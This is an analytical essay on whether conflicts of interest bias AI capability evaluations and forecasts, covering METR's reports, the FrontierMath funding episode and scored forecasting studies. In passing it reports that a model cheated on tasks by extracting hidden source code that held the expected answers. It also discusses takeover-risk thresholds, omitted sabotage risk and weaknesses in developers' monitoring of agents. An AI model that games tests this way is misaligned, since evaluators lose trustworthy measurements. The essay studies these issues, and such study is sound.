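| Evaluation of GPT-5, 2025 | OpenAI reviewed the report | METR removed some details but kept its conclusions and tone |
| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Anthropic could ask for redactions or veto the whole review | No redactions |
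| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI could block conclusions that relied on non-public information | No change to conclusions or tone |

Sato, a METR employee, said the cuts for GPT-5 were details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information (METR, 2026). But METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to do more, and warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

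The Anthropic review shows how a tester can limit the effect of a veto. METR began on 6 March 2026 under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly throughout that the review was under way, so if Anthropic had used its veto, outsiders would have noticed that the review was missing. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

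METR wrote two versions of its assessment of Anthropic's report. The first criticised the report as it stood, including the miscounted staff survey, and the second left out the problems that METR expected Anthropic to fix. METR published both and recommended the first. If it had published only the second, readers would have seen a more flattering assessment and might not have learned about the miscount.

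A reviewer who knows about a veto can soften a draft before the developer sees it, so the absence of redactions is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. Still, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in its published verdict. Control over the evidence may matter more than the veto. Because Anthropic redacted parts of the later assessment of acceleration, METR could publish its opinion but little of its best evidence.

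### A government institute and a commercial tester

Taxpayers fund AISI, so it does not have to alarm philanthropists to raise its budget. But it depends on ministers, who can change its purpose. In February 2025 the British government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. AISI also needs developers' cooperation to test models before release. It supports METR, so the two are not entirely independent sources when they agree.

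A tester that charges for its work has less need to please donors. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people using them, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid, as in larger and better-established industries. But if the developer pays, the tester depends on the same company for both income and access. Merely imagining that the company had hired them made the auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment somewhat more likely to approve its accounts. Fees could still improve testing, since organisations that work for free can't do much of it without rich donors.

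### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI receives donations and fees. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of new and very hard mathematics problems on which the leading models scored below 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25% (Fortune, 2025). The public learned only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

A contractor pointed out in a post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the first four versions of the benchmark's paper did not mention the company. According to The Decoder, the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems did not know OpenAI was involved. Most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

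Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the questions and solutions. For a set of 50 problems, still unfinished at the time, OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any model on the benchmark and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others.

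Epoch AI apologised in January 2025. Its contract had required OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. Epoch asked for that permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before o3 appeared. This explains why Epoch did not tell the public, but the contract would still have allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. The details about ownership and access came out only after the complaint.

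OpenAI benefited from a high score, which made its model look much closer to expert ability than rival models. Access to the solutions gave OpenAI an opportunity to inflate the score, but does not show that it did. A jump from 2% to 25% is the kind of evidence that shortens people's timelines, and for a month readers could not take OpenAI's role in the test into account.

Epoch AI now lists its paid work, which since 2024 has included projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it prefers partners who leave it full editorial independence. It also lists about $50 million in donations, nearly $48 million of it from Coefficient Giving. Epoch holds part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that these will give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most, but they also give it a modest financial interest in people believing that AI is advancing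 fast.

### Testers with the same friends

By September 2026, critics were attacking some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk (Curi, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026). In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman found the same names recurring on boards and staff lists in the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. For example, one METR board member had been a founding adviser of the AI research group Transluce.

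In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that the employment check in the forum's own independence standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also doesn't address the promise of future access, and it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These are real gaps, but Bak-Coleman also has views on the subject, dismissing warnings that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims". An evaluator's ties are evidence of a motive for bias, but they don't show that its results are biased.

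According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), disclosure and recusal can deal with financial conflicts of interest, but political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. For example, someone who joined a testing organisation because they feared AI might have no financial interest to disclose and no obvious reason to recuse themselves.

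Close ties also make agreement between testers less informative. If twelve testers' dates are each typically off by 12 months, averaging them cuts the error to about 3.5 months, provided that their errors are independent. If friends, funders and methods in common give each pair of errors a correlation of 0.5, the figure becomes

12 × √((1 + 11 × 0.5)/12) ≈ 8.8 months

Two independent testers would do slightly better. The real correlation is unknown, but counting twelve organisations as twelve separate opinions is probably too generous.

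### Choices within a test

A tester's stake in the result could influence the choice of tasks, the threshold for danger, the effort put into drawing out the model's abilities, or the wording of the result. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, describes these choices in unusual detail. METR mainly measured the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

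METR gave the model 170 tasks, including 90 of the 189 in its largest collection, and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It then looked through failed attempts for faulty tasks and removed seven, which raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure "highly biased" because it had not looked for faults that might have helped the model succeed. The check was one-sided, like Anthropic's follow-up with its staff, but it made the model look more capable rather than less. METR kept the lower figure as its main result and found that the same correction raised the estimate for the previous model, GPT-5, by about as much.

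Access also affected which dangers METR assessed. METR left out the danger that a model might sabotage work inside OpenAI, partly because a convincing assessment might have needed much closer collaboration with the company. Testers may therefore say least about the dangers that are hardest to examine from outside, even if they don't want to hide anything.

To decide whether danger was near, METR projected the time horizon six months ahead. Its pessimistic estimate, from the top of the range, was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR argued that even 20 hours would be too short for the dangers it was considering, which included AI that made AI researchers more than ten times as fast. It reasoned that such a speedup would require automating almost all engineering, because checking code takes people more than a tenth as long as writing it. METR concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from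 OpenAI's models over those six months was very low if the trend held.

A tester could have set the danger line at a fivefold speed-up to get an alarming result, or at twentyfold to please OpenAI. METR explained its choice, but outsiders can't check all of the explanation because OpenAI supplied confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit. METR also accepted OpenAI's unverified assurances that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve the model's performance and had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities. If those assurances were wrong, METR would have underestimated the model even if its own work was honest.

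There is little sign that METR held back in drawing out the model's abilities. It let the model process up to 32 million tokens (small units of text) per attempt, its highest limit so far, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. OpenAI's own scaffold did worse than METR's. But such tests are expensive, and METR relies on free tokens from developers. Access to information also matters. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reported that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, credited greater access and better methods with making the evaluation of GPT-5 more meaningful.

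Scoring can affect results even more than elicitation does. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

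METR's usual rule gives the most reassuring figure, 11.3 hours, just below the worst case METR had projected for two months earlier. The other two figures are far above that. A tester could have led with 270 hours to alarm donors or published only the 11.3 to please OpenAI. METR published all three and considered none of them robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

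An organisation's interests can affect its headlines even when its full report is careful. METR (2025) tries to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence upwards, because other people will summarise surprising findings if it does not. Its statements about GPT-5 still gave quite different impressions. The formal evaluation found that further incremental development was very unlikely to bring the dangers it studied unless the trend broke dramatically. Barnes told Transformer that the world was on track to have, within a couple of years, models that could do tasks lasting several days, but was not on track to handle them safely.

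METR's mild verdict on the model and alarming one on the future are what a tester under pressure from both donors and developers would produce. The evidence at the time also suggested both verdicts, since the length of tasks that models could complete was growing fast and current models still made basic mistakes. METR's later record fits the theory that pressure shaped its verdicts less well, because it includes findings that a tester that always protected its access would have avoided. In November 2026, METR contradicted Anthropic by finding it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the research threshold. Its staff had also published weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

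### What went unpublished

Testers have also published results that made danger seem further off. RAND found that a language model gave no significant benefit in planning a biological attack, and a later trial in a real laboratory found no significant benefit for novices on its core tasks. In METR's 2025 productivity trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on tasks from their own open-source projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. As the programmer Willison recounted, they took 19% longer when they could use AI. They still thought it had helped them.

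METR was surprised to find that AI slowed skilled programmers down in its trial. Sceptics could cite the result as evidence that AI was unlikely to be speeding up AI research very much. By publishing it, METR showed that it does not release only alarming findings.

But publishing the trial may not have hurt METR much. METR's donations page presents it as an example of what donors' money has achieved, next to the finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. Donors who want trustworthy evidence will value a tester more for publishing an awkward result. So METR has less incentive to alarm them than it first appears, but the trial is also weaker evidence that METR would publish a result that seriously hurt it.

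A few such cases also can't show how complete the published record is. Suppose testers finish 100 studies, 30 alarming and 70 reassuring. If they publish 27 of the alarming studies and 35 of the reassuring ones, the alarming share rises from 30% to 44%, but readers might not notice a problem because most of the published results are still reassuring. If developers instead block 18 of the alarming studies and testers publish everything else, the share falls to 15%. The public would see plenty of results of both kinds in either case.

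Measuring this bias requires knowing how many studies testers began and what happened to each, which outsiders can't work out from what testers publish. METR (2026) sorts its information, including information about its funding and relationships with developers, into six levels of confidentiality. The strictest level limits access even within the organisation. Developers would be unlikely to share secrets without such rules, but the same rules can prevent outsiders from learning that an evaluation was abandoned.

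## What scored forecasts show about bias

Almost everyone who forecasts dangerous AI capabilities has a stake in the answer, so knowing that a forecaster has one says little about whether they are biased. Comparing forecasts with outcomes is more useful because it shows in which direction each group erred. If stakes cause much of the error, groups with opposite stakes should err in opposite directions, and groups with no stake should have the smallest errors.

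A bias towards near dates can be hard to detect when everyone underestimates AI, because it makes forecasts more accurate. Researchers therefore need some questions on which people expected too much and some on which they expected too little. Suppose neutral forecasters are 20 percentage points too low on one question and 20 too high on another, and a stake in the outcome raises a campaigner's forecasts by 10 points. The campaigner is then 10 points too low on the first question and 30 too high on the second. That makes the campaigner more accurate than the neutral group on the first question and less accurate on the second, but 10 points higher on both. A steady gap like this suggests that at least one group is biased, but it doesn't show which one or why.

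### The argument from motive

Superforecasters are generalists who have ranked among the most accurate forecasters in tournaments. They have tended to expect less from AI than specialists do, and some people explain the gap by saying that specialists profit from alarm. But specialists at AI companies could also profit from reassurance, since fear brings regulation. The same argument could be made about nuclear war or climate change with almost no changes. Because it can explain either answer on any subject, it is weak evidence that a particular answer is biased.

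Suppose 30% of forecasters are biased, and a determined critic can find a motive for 95% of the biased ones and 90% of the rest. The chance that a forecaster with a motive is biased is then

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

Finding the motive has raised the critic's estimate by one percentage point.

Motives are still a reason to look for bias, because the experiments with mock trials and company valuations suggest that taking a side often changes what people believe. But knowing a forecaster's motives isn't enough to determine how large the bias is in a given forecast, or even its direction when the motives conflict. Virologists, for example, might win grants if the public fears AI-made viruses, but the same fear could bring tighter rules on their own experiments.

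### When AI would match top virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which people with an interest in biological risk forecast when AI would reach dangerous capabilities. The Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong results in geopolitical tournaments. It asked them about 13 possible AI capabilities, including when a model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

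Most participants expected this after 2030. But when the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the test to human teams, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a group of top virologists in April 2025. The typical forecast was more than five years too late. Participants also expected most of the other capabilities between 2030 and 2040, and the Institute thinks models have probably reached at least one of those too.

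The experts thought the test mattered. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if AI could match the top team. People who work on biosecurity benefit professionally when such dangers seem near, because funders then have more reason to support their work. If that incentive had dominated the experts' forecasts, their dates should have been too early.

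The generalists missed in the same direction, so the simplest explanation is an error both groups shared. The study can't rule out that the experts would have predicted even later dates without their stake. But it does show that any alarmist bias was too small to offset how much forecasters generally underestimated the speed at which models were improving on this kind of test.

### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

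A model's high score on a virology test does not mean that a novice using it can do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

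The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling a piece of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use as a tool. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, and the difference was far from statistically significant.

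Before anyone knew the results, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict them. These were the median forecasts:

| Forecasters | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups | Not reported |
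| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The virologists' median forecast implied that about 31 of the 77 people with AI would succeed, but only four did. Every group predicted too many successes, though the superforecasters came closest. So one sample of biology specialists expected AI to pass the virology test later than it did, and a different sample expected novices to succeed in the laboratory more often than they did. An interest in making danger seem near could explain only the second mistake.

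Even the second mistake looks less like alarm about AI when compared with the virologists' estimate for novices without AI, which was 23 points too high. The virologists' medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. This comparison is rough, because the difference between two medians need not match what any individual expected. Someone who wanted AI to look dangerous would have given a low estimate for novices with only the internet, to exaggerate the difference AI makes. The virologists seem mainly to have misjudged how hard their work is for a beginner, perhaps because they learned it long ago.

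The differences between groups are uncertain because there were so few forecasters. None of the comparisons that Parry and colleagues report was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The closest to significance was between virologists and everyone else on success with AI (p = 0.065). When the researchers repeatedly resampled their data, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the resamples, which suggests a real difference but could be chance. The trial was also small, and its four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%. The superforecasters' 16% was just above that range, while the virologists' 40% was clearly too high.

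The trial also leaves open the possibility that the models helped. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of them completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of people without it. In a pooled analysis that they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit.

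In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors gave reasons why it might understate the danger outside the laboratory. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and 40% never uploaded an image, which might have helped them find out why an experiment had failed. Four new frontier models also came out during the trial. The author added that the result still suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

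These objections are reasonable, but a forecaster who raises them only against a reassuring trial is scrutinizing just one side of the evidence. They should also ask whether an alarming benchmark score overstates what a novice could do. Some forecasters did accept the unwelcome result. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after seeing it, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasters' disagreement narrowed. The 30 who did not move may have been stubborn, or they may have thought that outbreaks depend on much more than whether novices can do these tasks.

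### Benchmarks in 2025 and a wrong guess about incentives

People who expect AI to arrive soon and do great harm might overestimate its progress. Epoch AI, with the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest, scored a survey that tests this. AI Digest had recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and social media, to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

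| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. This is not the pattern we would expect if fear or enthusiasm made them exaggerate progress. They did overestimate public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. This may be because worried people overestimate how many others share their worry.

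Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores. The second group was only slightly more accurate overall, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Knowing when respondents expected human-level machines was therefore little help in predicting how accurate they would be over one year.

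The 20-point miss on Cybench matters most here. Many of the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts argued that companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, but companies did report them. The respondents had noticed a real motive, but adjusting for it made their forecasts less accurate. They may have overlooked the opposite motive, that companies can use a high hacking score to show that their model is capable.

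Some made the same mistake about OpenAI's own danger ratings. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigned to its models in several areas during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three happened. The average Brier penalty for these medians is

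(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but the biggest error was on the most serious danger, which respondents underestimated. According to Epoch AI, this was mainly because they doubted that models could give people with basic training meaningful help to make such weapons, and only in small part because they were suspicious of OpenAI's incentives.

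The laboratory trial makes it harder to say that the forecasters were wrong about how much models helped novices. The survey question depended on OpenAI's classification, which OpenAI could have raised as a precaution, without proof that novices could do more. A forecaster who correctly believed that models gave little practical help could therefore have lost points. A question on a fourth danger, persuasion, never got an answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

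### Who was too slow

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts from superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, that researchers had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

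Many of the forecasts come from an expert panel that makes precise predictions every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues set up the panel and described it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). It began with 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere, and the Forecasting Research Institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined in August 2025. He predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most participants expected, but models reached 94% by September. He also predicted a top score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast too, but the best model had reached 53% a year before the deadline.

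Researchers' largest forecasting error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. AI researchers gain status and funding when their field looks promising, so a simple theory of self-interest would have predicted that their dates would be too early.

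#### Checking the ranking

Another wave of the same panel partly supports Todd's account. Participants predicted in April and May 2026 how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was above the public's median and close to the other two with more than seven months of the year left, so all three groups had probably underestimated AI progress.

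But superforecasters did not predict the slowest progress on this question, or on two others in the same wave. They expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at that success rate by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Their median year for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. In the panel's first three waves, superforecasters had predicted less progress than experts in 26% of comparisons and more in only 4%, with no clear difference in the rest. Todd's ranking therefore describes superforecasters' earlier forecasts better than their recent ones. They seem to have responded to new evidence, which would be surprising if a fixed interest controlled their answers.

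Older results support the first half of this story. The Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists, and by 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
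|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were surprised, but the superforecasters were more surprised. Participants in an AI tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus also underestimated progress on benchmarks, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. Strategic misreporting is therefore unlikely to explain the general underestimation, since participants who expected faster progress could have earned more by forecasting it. Piper and a co-author likewise found that researchers, superforecasters and most others did not foresee the progress in language models in 2022 and 2023.

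#### Scoring before the deadline

Todd's method may exaggerate how one-sided the errors were. In October, a grader can already tell that a year-end forecast was too low if AI has passed it, but can't tell that one was too high until the year ends. Suppose that of 20 such forecasts, 10 will prove too low and 10 too high. If AI has passed seven of the low ones by October, the grader will find seven misses, all too low, even though the full set is balanced.

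Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own median for the leading developers was $225 billion. He concedes this may be too high, but nobody can call it a miss until the year ends. Checking forecasts before their deadlines does not explain the large errors on benchmarks, however. The programming score, for instance, was already more than double Todd's forecast a year before the deadline.

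Todd also has a stake. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he publishes a newsletter about it. His admission that his own forecasts underestimated benchmark progress is candid, but it also supports his argument that people should take fast progress more seriously. Readers can check most of his figures against the public scores, though his verdict on company leaders depends more on which of their many statements he chose and how he read them.

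A different selection of predictions makes the leaders look worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September and counted one as a success. The four failures include Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and a forecast by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site is anonymous and deliberately chooses the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about leaders in general. It also marks each prediction as either right or wrong, so one that comes true a year late counts as a failure, whereas Todd's rule would treat it as only slightly optimistic.

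### Who missed in which direction

The stakes in this table are guesses based on people's occupations, because none of these studies recorded what individual forecasters stood to gain.

| Group | Likely stake | Question | Direction of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and biosecurity experts | Funding if danger seems near; rules on their own work | When AI would match top virologists | Over five years too late |
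| Superforecasters and other generalists | Little | The same | Over five years too late |
| Virologists | As for other biology experts | How many novices would succeed with AI | Too high by 35 points |
| Superforecasters | Little | The same | Too high by 11 points |
| AI Digest's respondents | Many worry about AI | Cybench score at the end of 2025 | Too low by 20 points |
| AI researchers | Status and funding if AI looks promising | When AI would solve a famous mathematics problem | Almost 30 years too late |
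| Superforecasters | Little | AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament | Too low, by more than AI specialists |
| Company leaders | Sales, investment and influence over the law | Broad predictions of what AI would soon do | Somewhat too early |

Only the company leaders' forecasts fit a simple theory of self-interest. Under that theory, superforecasters should have been the most accurate group throughout, because they have little to gain from any date. They predicted the slowest progress on early benchmarks, but their forecasts for the laboratory trial were the closest to the result. Virologists' forecasts for the trial were the least accurate, mostly because they overestimated how well novices would do without AI.

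A steady gap between generalists and specialists would explain this better. Specialists usually expected more to happen, which made their forecasts more accurate when AI improved quickly and less accurate when novices struggled. The gap also appears in forecasts about climate technology, which have nothing to do with dangerous AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and climate specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

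Specialists might expect more because they want their field to matter, because optimists chose to enter it, or because they know of projects that outsiders don't. Superforecasters might expect less because assuming that little will change has worked well for them on political questions. On most questions in the tournament, predicting no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Over all the questions scored so far, Forecasting Research Institute staff found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. They also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction or other disasters by 2100.

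Superforecasters do have a stake in when AI will replace them. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, the company that sells their predictions, objected to headlines about AI catching up on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, because superforecasters still led the overall ranking. In July 2026, however, the Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on that test, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville had argued a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, and he now thinks it is close. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in AI forecasting well. A wish to remain useful could have made superforecasters underrate AI more generally, but nobody has tested this.

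### Inside knowledge and related questions

Company leaders' relatively good record could come from better information rather than fair judgement. They see results from unreleased models and know how much computing power they are about to buy. A leader who privately expects AI to gain an ability in 12 months but says six months to impress investors could still be more accurate than an outsider who honestly says five years. Leaders can therefore be biased even if their forecasts are relatively accurate. Their optimism isn't proof of bias either, since people who believe in fast progress are also more likely to start AI companies.

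Comparing questions where inside knowledge helps with questions where it doesn't could separate inside knowledge from bias. The head of an AI company should have a large advantage in predicting next year's benchmark scores, but a much smaller one in predicting national unemployment, which depends on thousands of other employers. If leaders predict the scores accurately but predict effects on jobs far too early, a stake in AI or a general enthusiasm for it becomes a more likely explanation. Todd reports that most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Some of the leaders' boldest predictions about jobs extend to 2030, so nobody can score them yet.

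The expert panel allows a rough comparison of people with and without a commercial stake. In the panel's first three waves, the Institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the 5% level. The Institute concluded that the groups expected much the same future. This counts against a large effect of working in industry, but only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the industry average could hide a strong bias among them.

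The number of questions also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A better model usually does better at mathematics, programming and hacking together, so a forecaster who underestimates one score will probably underestimate the others. If each pair of errors on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey has a correlation of 0.6, they carry about as much information about someone's general tendency as

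5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5

independent questions. A few surprising releases, such as OpenAI's o3, can then decide which group looks wise. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result before the company announced o3 and about 10% above it afterwards.

Benchmarks are also poor substitutes for capability thresholds. In a study by Scale Labs and academic partners, novices with AI beat trained experts on several on-screen biology tasks. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with AI rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. A forecaster who predicts every on-screen score correctly could still expect AI to reach the lower biological threshold years before it does, while one who dismisses the scores could miss when they start to matter.

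### Developers' forecasts of their own thresholds

No developer appears to have published a dated forecast of when its own models would cross a capability threshold and then had it scored. OpenAI's statement that o3 was "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats included no date or probability. Karnofsky's account of what Anthropic's leaders expected within two years was a recollection, and Anthropic did not publish the forecasts behind its declaration of November 2026. The estimates that developers must give the EU's AI Office could eventually provide forecasts to score, but developers need not publish them.

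The closest thing to a scored threshold forecast is the set of predictions about OpenAI's risk levels in the 2025 survey. Outsiders made those predictions without access to OpenAI's unreleased models, and they were partly guessing how the company would apply its own rules. Company leaders have made many dated predictions, but mostly about general intelligence, programming or jobs. There is therefore no track record to show whether developers place their own thresholds too far in the future, as some critics believe and some developers deny.

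## Adversarial collaboration between people who disagree

Developers and their critics could investigate together whether developers misjudge their own thresholds, since there is no track record to show this. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree on its terms before they see the results. Neither side has to be impartial, because the method relies on each side to quickly notice when the other is distorting the evidence.

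### A dispute about Linda

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, described the method under this name and believed it was new. Four months later they apologised in an *Erratum* (2001), having learned that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had published a similar collaboration in 1988.

Their dispute was about how people judge probability. In one experiment, participants read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most rated it more probable that she is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people make this error because they judge probability by how closely Linda resembles a type.

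Researchers can also ask how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the error survived in this version only because the word "and" is ambiguous. "Bank tellers and active feminists" could mean everyone who is either, just as a party for "friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues. Hertwig proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he expected to remove the error. Kahneman accepted the phrase but predicted that the error would remain. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. These were the average estimates out of 100, with different students judging each description:

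| Experiment | Bank tellers | Feminist bank tellers, "and" | Feminist bank tellers, "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed by both: one unrelated item alongside | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Hertwig's follow-up: nothing alongside | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Kahneman's follow-up: five other items, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman was right about the new phrase in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig was right in the second. If they had worked separately, each could have published only the results that suited him. Instead, Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was just one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that the error disappears under some conditions, which had come as "a complete surprise" to him. They still disagreed about why it disappears.

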